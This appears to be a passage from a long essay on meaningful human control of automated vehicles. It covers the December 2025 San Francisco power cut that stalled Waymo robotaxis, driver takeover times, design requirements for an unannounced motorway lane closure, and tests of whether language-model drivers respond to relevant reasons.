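Lorries in a platoon at least exchange data. A pedestrian and an automated car have to guess each other's intentions, and the pedestrian may exploit the car's caution by stepping out in front of it. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio examine three remedies that the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had discussed:

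- Engineers can make automated cars imitate human drivers, including their mild speeding. Other people then find the cars easier to predict, but engineers end up deciding which traffic laws to ignore, which is a legislator's job.
- Governments can make people behave more like the cars, with speed limiters or wearable devices that buzz a pedestrian at a risky moment. This costs freedom and privacy, and pedestrians never chose to share the road with automated cars.
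- Designers can hand the difficult situations back to a driver, which brings back the takeover problem.

Mecacci and colleagues think that each remedy takes control away from somebody or gives it to the wrong person. They would therefore treat coordination as a question about control, namely whose reasons the crossing, the cars and the signals should follow at a given moment. They illustrate this with a zebra crossing and four levels: pedestrians and cyclists at the bottom, then drivers and passengers, then vehicle designers, and the road authority and society's rules at the top. The system should respond to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of every level above it.

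If a pedestrian crosses lawfully, the cars stop, and a partially automated car stops even if its driver wants to keep going. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing just to block traffic, priority passes to the people in the car, who may honk, steer carefully around the pedestrian, or leave the response to the software. They still may not hit the pedestrian, because the highest-priority rules forbid it.

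This gives pedestrians much more influence than the Operational Process Design diagram does, where their wishes reach designers only indirectly. But it is hard to tell which case applies. Someone standing on a crossing may be obstructing traffic, or may be lost or looking for dropped keys. Mecacci and colleagues leave this to further research and suggest that clever physical design could partly solve the problem. A raised crossing, for instance, slows every vehicle regardless of the pedestrian's motives.

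Their use of the tracing condition is less convincing. They say designers should ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness to be controllers. Taken literally, this excludes a six-year-old. A car would still stop for the child because the law requires it, but the system would be protecting the child without being under the child's control. That is probably the right outcome, and it means not every pedestrian can be a controller.

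### What metros and ships can teach

Metro operators avoid most of these problems by keeping other people off the track. In 2018, 64 fully automated metros ran in 42 cities. Copenhagen's metro has been driverless since 2002 and has run around the clock since 2009. Its track is separate from all other traffic, control room staff watch continuously, and the platforms are designed to keep passengers away from moving trains. Calvert and colleagues found no known major accident on such systems caused primarily by an automation failure, though they note that operators report minor mishaps less systematically.

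A city cannot do the same with its streets, because people live, shop and make deliveries on them. Motorways come closest, but even there drivers stop in a lane, as in San Antonio, and crews set up roadworks. A car that stops because its automation cannot continue can also block an ambulance, whereas a stopped train blocks its own line, where nothing else should be running.

Control rooms are easier to copy than fences, and shipping illustrates why they matter. In one study that Calvert and colleagues cite, researchers reviewed 100 shipping accidents and asked how each might have gone without a crew. They expected fewer groundings, but worse consequences from groundings and fires because nobody would be on board to respond. Calvert and colleagues conclude that automated transport needs back-up control centres and fast emergency services. They also report that operators of systems that automatically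 hold a ship in position described the job as "99% boredom and 1% panic". Robotaxi fleets have control centres too, and one of these was overwhelmed in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. By evening, many of them were standing still at junctions.

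The cars could recognise the dark signals, and Waymo had designed them to treat each one as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, the answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

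Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 cases according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

The request for confirmation is the kind of safety buffer that Calvert and colleagues recommend. Waymo introduced it early on as a precaution, and it had worked in smaller outages. However, it relies on other people's attention, which, unlike extra braking distance, can run out. The requests usually come at different times and for different reasons, but in a power cut hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

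Smith, a lawyer and engineer, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in the right order. That is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Even a model of a single company's fleet therefore has to include the traffic around each car.

During the power outages, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, SFMTA reports. The calls totalled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. For a fire near Grant Avenue, the city sent its keep-out message at 5.32 pm and again at 5.37, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher who called about it was on hold at 5.53. By then, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's chief executive about the blocked crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling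 of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

This had already happened on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the same hotline without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. The company therefore had six months' warning that its link to the emergency services was weak.

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, so the suspension did not quickly clear the streets. The agency cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

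Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need to ask less often. In March 2026, it told city supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize problems.

SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. SFCTA is working with a neighbouring county on shared emergency protocols. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, San Francisco now also uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

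The city still cannot check whether Waymo has done enough. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer said that the number of stopped cars was confidential (transcript in California Public Utilities Commission, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). The company published the number three weeks later, but not the locations or durations of the stops. In March it also declined to say how many remote assistants it has per car, the figure that would best show how it might cope with another surge.

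### Relying on the car alone

Some engineers would take the opposite lesson from that evening, that designers should put everything the car needs on board. They would argue that a car that depends on road infrastructure fails when the infrastructure does, which may be when emergency crews most need clear streets. Paint fades, snow covers signs, and somebody can forge a wireless message. Road authorities are numerous and often short of money, so a manufacturer that waits for all of them to upgrade will wait for decades. Each outside source of information also adds another party to blame after a crash, which could widen the responsibility gap. Waymo says it develops its software for "the world as it is, including when infrastructure fails".

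This argument is right about basic safety. A car should be able to cross a dark junction and get out of an ambulance's way without outside messages. The power cut partly supports the argument, since the cars that stood still were waiting for outside help, but that help came from Waymo's own control centre, not from the city. No sensor on a car can detect that a whole district has lost power, or that a fire engine will need the street in five minutes. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more outside information by marking the blackout area for them.

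The opposing case is therefore about what the car should depend on, and it does not justify leaving the road out of the model. Engineers can find out what a car will do without signals, markings or a phone connection only if their model includes those things and lets them fail, including several at once. Smith points out that if the outage had also taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote assistance.

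Preparing for one failure may help little with the next. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that several Waymo cars had caused traffic jams when they could not get through flooded streets during a storm. The company paused its service again. San Francisco's agencies are planning for a major earthquake, which could damage the roads and cut power and communications on the same day.

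## Turning a system model into design requirements

A model of the whole traffic system is useful to a carmaker if it leads to concrete requirements that engineers can build to and test, especially ones the carmaker would otherwise have missed. For example, engineers can't build a car from the instruction "follow human reasons", but they can build one that starts to slow at least 200 metres before a closed lane, and test it with a row of cones.

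Suppose a partially automated car is travelling along a motorway at 120 km/h, and its driver is meant to be supervising. A crew has just closed the lane ahead after a crash. There are cones across the lane but no advance signs, and the road authority has not yet sent out a message. If the car's sensors recognise the closure from 200 metres away, the car will reach it in six seconds at that speed.

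### From seconds to metres

The 2 to 26 seconds that Calvert and colleagues quote for takeovers comes from Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). In that simulator study, 26 people drove at 70 mph and had to take over when requested, at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds (Claims Journal, 2017). At 120 km/h, a car travels about 67 metres in 2 seconds and 867 metres in 26 seconds. Drivers would probably need less than 26 seconds in an emergency, because the situations in the study were not critical and drivers could take their time. But drivers with a distracting task were slower and varied more. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise, as Banks and colleagues do, designing for the whole range of times.

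In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, mostly involving systems that ask the driver to take over. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually steering or braking.

| Finding in the review | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers | 1.14 s | 38 m |
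| Average across 520 cases in published studies | 2.72 s | 91 m |
| Slowest average among those cases | 19.79 s | 660 m |
| Warning times that researchers recommended after experiments | 5 to 15 s | 167 to 500 m |
| Average takeover time plus the average margin in those recommendations | 8.65 s | 288 m |

The real-car figure is low, perhaps because many of the people in those cars were test drivers who expected to take over. The bottom row matters most to a designer, since a driver who has just touched the brake has not yet avoided the hazard. Liang and colleagues define the warning time as the takeover time plus a "takeover buffer", which expresses the Delft group's safety buffer in seconds.

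All these times start from a request, and a Level 2 car may never make one. At this speed, a car with Ford's cut-off would not slow for a stationary vehicle, and it might treat the cones the same way. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the best evidence on unprompted takeovers, with 16,446 recordings collected from 364 drivers on real roads. It looks closely at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, by which time a car at a constant 120 km/h would have travelled another 40 metres.

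These drivers recorded themselves with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, so they are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most drivers. Every recording also shows a driver taking over. Designers can therefore use the data to study how a response develops, but not to estimate how often drivers fail to respond.

With the hard braking assumed for the highway pilot, the car takes about 80 metres to stop, so a driver warned 200 metres before the lane closure must start braking within 3.6 seconds. A driver who responds in 2.72 seconds stops with about 30 metres to spare, but one who needs five seconds reaches the cones at about 90 km/h unless they can steer into a free adjacent lane.

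### Four properties

The tracking and tracing conditions do not specify what an engineer should do about that driver. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to address this with four properties that a system under human control should have. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, brainstormed what would satisfy the two conditions and sorted the ideas into these properties. The paper gives no speeds or percentages, so those in the requirements below are illustrative.

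**A moral operational design domain.** An ordinary operational design domain describes where a system can work, and the moral version adds where it ought to. A hammer can injure somebody, but people accept its use only for driving nails. Designers would list everyone the system affects, find out their reasons through interviews and workshops, and build in limits. Aircraft already have something similar in flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot from commanding a manoeuvre outside safe bounds. The car in the example can pass a road crew at 120 km/h, but the crew would object, so the requirement might be that the system never exceeds 80 km/h within 100 metres of a suspected closure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce and that their boundaries will stay unclear.

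People and software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. Calvert and colleagues give the example of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, partly because the pilots did not know that a new automatic control system was on board. On the motorway, the driver may believe that the car will brake for cones while the software relies on the driver to watch the road. The car should therefore show whether it has recognised the closure, and check that the driver is attentive before relying on them. A tester can stop the simulator at that moment and ask drivers what they expect the car to do next.

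Nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than authority. The driver in the example has full authority, since the pedals work, but may be unable to stop within 200 metres. A carmaker could then make the driver responsible for stopping only where, say, 95 per cent of ordinary drivers can respond in time, and the car would have to stop itself everywhere else.

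**Actions should be linked to people who know they are responsible.** Whoever chooses the warning distance should know at the time that they are answerable for it, and after a crash an investigator should be able to trace the late warning back to that choice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this is stricter than the original tracing condition. The carmaker must therefore record who set the distance, on what evidence, and who approved it.

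Each property yields a requirement that a carmaker could fail to meet. The ability rule may be the most useful because it turns an argument about blame into a measurement. George and colleagues have already used the list in their simulator study. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that the properties are necessary but not sufficient, and that a system can have each of them to varying degrees. They also say that the properties are not yet design guidelines.

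### Requirements that conflict

The four views of control would lead to different requirements for the same closure.

| View | Requirement | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human reasons throughout the traffic system | The road authority sends a message when the crew closes the lane, and the car slows for it | The message never goes out, or the car receives it and keeps its speed |
| Safety limits and feedback | The car starts to brake while the gap is still longer than its stopping distance, and somebody monitors how often it does not | The car brakes too late, or nobody knows how often it has |
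| What the driver can do | The warning comes early enough for slow drivers, and the car stops without the driver when that is impossible | A slow driver runs out of time and the car carries on |
| Regulators and companies | The system works only on approved roads, and the company reports near misses at closures | The system switches on elsewhere, or a near miss goes unreported |

Some evidence supports having the car stop without the driver. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies in which drivers in some situations had almost no chance of regaining stable control. Those researchers recommended that the car stop automatically in those situations, without requesting a takeover.

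That requirement conflicts with the safety of the people behind, which is the concern that led Ford to its cut-off. A false alarm would endanger them unnecessarily. Allowing the driver to override the stop helps with false alarms, but it also lets a confused driver cancel a stop that was needed.

A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the warning time grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse if it is much too long, because drivers may take the warning for a false alarm. Researchers in one experiment found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. Older people in another study preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. At 120 km/h, a car travels 1.5 kilometres in 45 seconds, which is far beyond the sensor range of the car in the example, so only a message from the road authority could give that much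 warning.

A regulator that limits where the system works cannot exclude a stretch of road for a closure that nobody has announced. It could allow the system only on roads whose operators send messages promptly, but then the system might switch off every few miles and leave drivers unsure who is driving. A lower speed limit is cruder but more dependable. At 100 km/h, the driver has 5.2 seconds to start braking instead of 3.6, though faster traffic has to overtake.

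Requiring a report of every takeover would make the useful cases hard to find. Drivers in Wang and Zhou's study took over for many reasons, including turns and red lights, and the researchers had to review the recordings to separate those takeovers from the rest. But requiring reports only when the time to collision is under two seconds would miss a careful driver who brakes early every week because the car never detects closures on a particular road.

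Compromise can ease some of these conflicts. If the car warns the driver at 200 metres while slowing to 80 km/h at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, the driver has about 6.5 seconds to start hard braking instead of 3.6, and the traffic behind approaches a slowing car rather than a stationary one. A false alarm delays everyone by a few seconds. This combination seems better than either a warning alone or an immediate emergency stop, and it comes from considering the driver, the crew and the following traffic together. But it still exposes the people behind to some risk for the sake of the crew, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

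### Letting software weigh the reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, tried to put that weighing into a formula. They started from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a slow cyclist because double solid lines prohibited overtaking. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. They considered the reasons of three people. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to get on with the trip, and the cyclist doesn't want the car to pass too close or follow for long.

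Each person gives every possible manoeuvre a score between 0 and 1 at each moment, and the software averages these over the manoeuvre. It then combines them:

Score = balance × (*w*₁ × policymaker + *w*₂ × driver + *w*₃ × cyclist)

The weights add up to 1. The balance factor is 1 when they are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero, which is meant to stop designers from ignoring someone. When the score for the current behaviour falls below 0.7, the software generates and scores alternatives. Suryana and colleagues compared four: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Changing the weights, sometimes only slightly, could change which option scored highest.

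Oddly, a method for respecting everyone's reasons favours the closest pass. This is probably because it averages over time, and the moment alongside the cyclist is short while the wait behind is long. The lane rule is also soft. A car one metre over the line still scores 0.82 for compliance, although Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer would see a clear offence.

The balance factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four manoeuvres by the same number and cannot change which one is chosen. The paper also miscalculates the balance for weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, reporting 0.487 when the printed formula gives 0.40. The reported figure matches the formula without its denominator.

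Averaging would be dangerous in the lane closure. A ten-second manoeuvre that satisfied the road crew until it hit the cones in the last half-second could still average 0.95 on the crew's score. Engineers would first have to rule out every manoeuvre that breaks a safety limit of the kind STPA produces, and use the score only to choose among the rest. Suryana and colleagues intend their method as a layer on top of existing planning software, which would normally reject collisions.

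The formula's main advantage is that it makes trade-offs between people visible. Engineers at Ford weighed people in stopped cars against people in the traffic behind, but there are no published figures for how much weight they gave each group. With a score, a regulator could see the weights, or work backwards from a car's behaviour to weights that would explain it. Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could do this during type approval without seeing the manufacturer's source code, but they offer no method for deciding what the weights should be.

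### When software meets its objective and misses the point

The scoring method requires software that lays out its options for comparison, which learned systems may not do. Engineers choose an objective, such as the share of objects the software labels correctly, and training adjusts the software until it does well on it. Calvert and colleagues warn that a system can do well on its objective and still behave in a way nobody wanted. Their examples are cars that misidentified a crossing truck or an approaching tunnel. They think the software probably labelled its distorted input as it had been trained to, but the people in the car wanted it to avoid the truck.

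A detector for lane closures could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of the closures in its test set and so meets its target. If the 1 per cent it misses are mostly closures without advance signs, it will fail in the situation in the example. The target also counts missing a cone on the verge the same as missing a cone in the car's path, although only the second error could kill a road worker.

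Calvert and colleagues suggest bringing the objective closer to the human reason, which here could mean penalising a missed cone more heavily when it is in the lane. They also want a built-in check against a basic set of human reasons, and connections between the parts of the system that carry those reasons from perception to braking. For instance, if the detector is only 60 per cent sure that it sees cones, it should pass that uncertainty to the planning software instead of just reporting that the lane is clear, and the software should slow the vehicle.

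Learning on the road adds a further problem. Calvert and colleagues describe a neural network that other researchers developed to steer and brake around obstacles when a driver could not reasonably take over in time. Its developers say that it keeps the car more stable as it gains experience. That is a good reason to have it practise in simulation, because road crews should not be exposed to it while it is inexperienced. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also point to statistical methods that detect when road conditions no longer match the training data, for example after a road authority adopts a new kind of barrier. A sensible requirement would be to send such warnings to an engineer who has the authority to restrict the system.

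In 2023, Calvert and colleagues thought that software that learns the whole driving task was still very far off. Researchers have since put much more work into networks that turn camera images directly into driving actions. Such a network may have no intermediate step where engineers can insert a check or read a score. If so, they can only vary its inputs and see whether its behaviour changes for the right reasons.

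### Testing whether a model responds to reasons

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to testing vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Researchers are trying these models out as decision-makers for cars. The models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any decision, but the explanation may have had nothing to do with it. The test therefore checks whether the decision changes when the reasons do, regardless of how good the explanation sounds.

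The researchers reused the scenario of a cyclist on a no-overtaking road, but this time the cyclist rode at 13 km/h. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions an image of the road and a description of the situation, and asked each to decide whether to overtake. Some prompts also listed 13 kinds of reason from interviews with experts, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, and instructed the model that avoiding physical harm always comes first. Most experts had recommended overtaking. The researchers ran each combination 30 times.

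No model chose to overtake without the list of reasons. When given the list, GPT-4.1 chose to overtake in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when also prompted to reason step by step or to compare alternatives. The smallest model chose to overtake at most 11 times in any condition.

In the second stage, Suryana and colleagues kept the most successful prompt and added an oncoming car. They then varied the situation and fitted a statistical model to the decisions.

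| Situation | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, nobody behind, 12 seconds spent behind the cyclist | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds spent behind the cyclist | 11.9% (no clear effect) |
| Model may explain itself only in a few sentences | 0.2% |

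The response to the oncoming car makes sense. The response to the hurried passenger is the opposite of what it should be, and a longer wait, which should matter to both cyclist and driver, had no clear effect. The last row is the most worrying because the length of an explanation had a very large effect on the decision, even though it is not a reason for or against overtaking. Explanation length should not affect the decisions of a system under meaningful human control.

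The length of an answer also affects how long it takes to arrive. Without a length limit, answers took about 17 to 20 seconds, while short ones took about 4 to 6. At 120 km/h, the car would travel about 570 to 670 metres while waiting for a long answer, so it would reach a closure 200 metres ahead well before the answer came. Even a short answer would use up most or all of the six seconds the car would take to reach the closure.

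The researchers also ran the model in a driving simulator using the short answers, and it sensibly overtook on a clear road and stayed behind when a car was coming. But with no limit on answer length, the same prompt had led the model to overtake in 93 per cent of runs when an oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away. Suryana and colleagues count this as agreement with the experts, although the experts' recommendation was for a road with no oncoming traffic.

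Another reason for caution is that the researchers selected the prompt because it agreed with the experts, so its agreement is not independent evidence. They also never tried a list of irrelevant reasons, or one that put the law first, so it is hard to tell whether the models weighed the reasons or would break a rule when given any long list of considerations. Suryana and colleagues say that they measured behaviour and cannot show how the model uses the reasons internally. They also left out newer models because of cost and access, so the percentages may not hold for those models.

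The procedure is better than these first results. A carmaker could show its software the same cones with and without a crew, or with and without a lorry close behind, and check that its braking changes. It could also change irrelevant details, such as the colour of the crew's van, and check that the braking stays the same. Engineers can run these tests even if nobody understands the system's inner workings.

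### Objections from engineers

Critics of meaningful human control have called it ill-defined and said that it gives engineers no concrete guidance. A carmaker could claim that its car has a moral operational design domain, compatible representations and the other properties, and nobody could prove otherwise. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly concede this by saying that how much of each property is enough depends on the case. They hold that a system wholly lacking any of the properties is not under meaningful human control, but this rules out few designs beyond the worst. The requirements for the lane closure show that the vagueness can be fixed, but somebody has to supply the numbers, and a company that sets its own can choose ones that are easy to meet.

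Researchers also have not agreed on a score for control. The Delft group alone has produced a sum of tracking and tracing, the evaluation cascade and the weighted score for manoeuvres, which measure different things. Even researchers who study only takeovers have not settled on a measure. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went. Some researchers count a long minimum time to collision as a sign of quality, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. A regulator could do without a single score and set separate limits for stopping distance, driver response and record-keeping, just as crash tests measure the forces on the head, chest and legs separately.

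The objection about adoption is harder to answer, because there appears to be no public evidence that any carmaker has used the Delft framework, the four properties or a reasons score to design a car on sale. Calvert and colleagues conclude that manufacturers and regulators do not explicitly adhere to meaningful human control. They say carmakers design for safety, comfort and particular functions. They want governments to require an enforceable action plan from each carmaker. Industry has made more use of system-safety methods, for example in FAW's work on its highway pilot.

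Carmakers may adopt the ideas behind meaningful human control without using its vocabulary. A camera that checks the driver's eyes addresses whether the driver is able to do what they are responsible for, and Britain's authorised companies will have to accept responsibility in advance. But if ordinary safety engineering and law lead to the same requirements, a carmaker can reasonably ask what the vocabulary adds.

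Aviation offers indirect evidence that designing around human abilities helps prevent accidents. Airlines introduced automation gradually and with their pilots' involvement, and have about one accident per million flights. Calvert and colleagues cite research that found accident rates for unmanned aircraft about 100 times those of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of poorly designed controls and displays. The comparison is rough because unmanned aircraft do different jobs and, with nobody on board, their operators may accept more risk.

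### A fair test

A fair test would give several teams of engineers the same motorway system and budget. Half would use their normal safety process, including STPA if they already use it, and half would add one of the models of human control to theirs. Each team would write its requirements and change the software. Assessors who did not know which team had produced which system would then test each one in situations that no team had seen, including an unannounced lane closure.

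The organisers would have to fix the measures and pass marks before anybody started:

- **Stopping.** The car or driver avoids the cones, with drivers who have already had hours of uneventful driving.
- **False alarms.** The car does not brake hard for signs, bridges or cones on the verge.
- **Traffic behind.** Following vehicles have room to slow down.
- **Responsiveness.** Braking changes when a crew is present and stays the same when only irrelevant details change.
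- **Records.** The team can name, within a day, who chose the warning distance and what they knew.

If 60 randomly chosen drivers all stop in time, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 similar drivers would fail. If they test only ten drivers and all of them stop, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in four. The drivers also need to differ in age and training. In a study that Calvert and colleagues cite, people who had only read the manual took almost ten times as long to give the road their full attention as people with specific training, so a test on trained staff would make the car look safer than it would be with untrained drivers.

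To show that the model helps, the teams using it would have to write requirements that the other teams missed, and those requirements would have to improve the results. If both groups produced the same car, the model would have failed as a design tool, whatever its philosophical merits. After release, the manufacturer would count closures encountered, hard stops and near misses per million miles, before and after each update. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison yet. The simulator part would cost little compared with developing a driving system, and carmakers already have most of the equipment.
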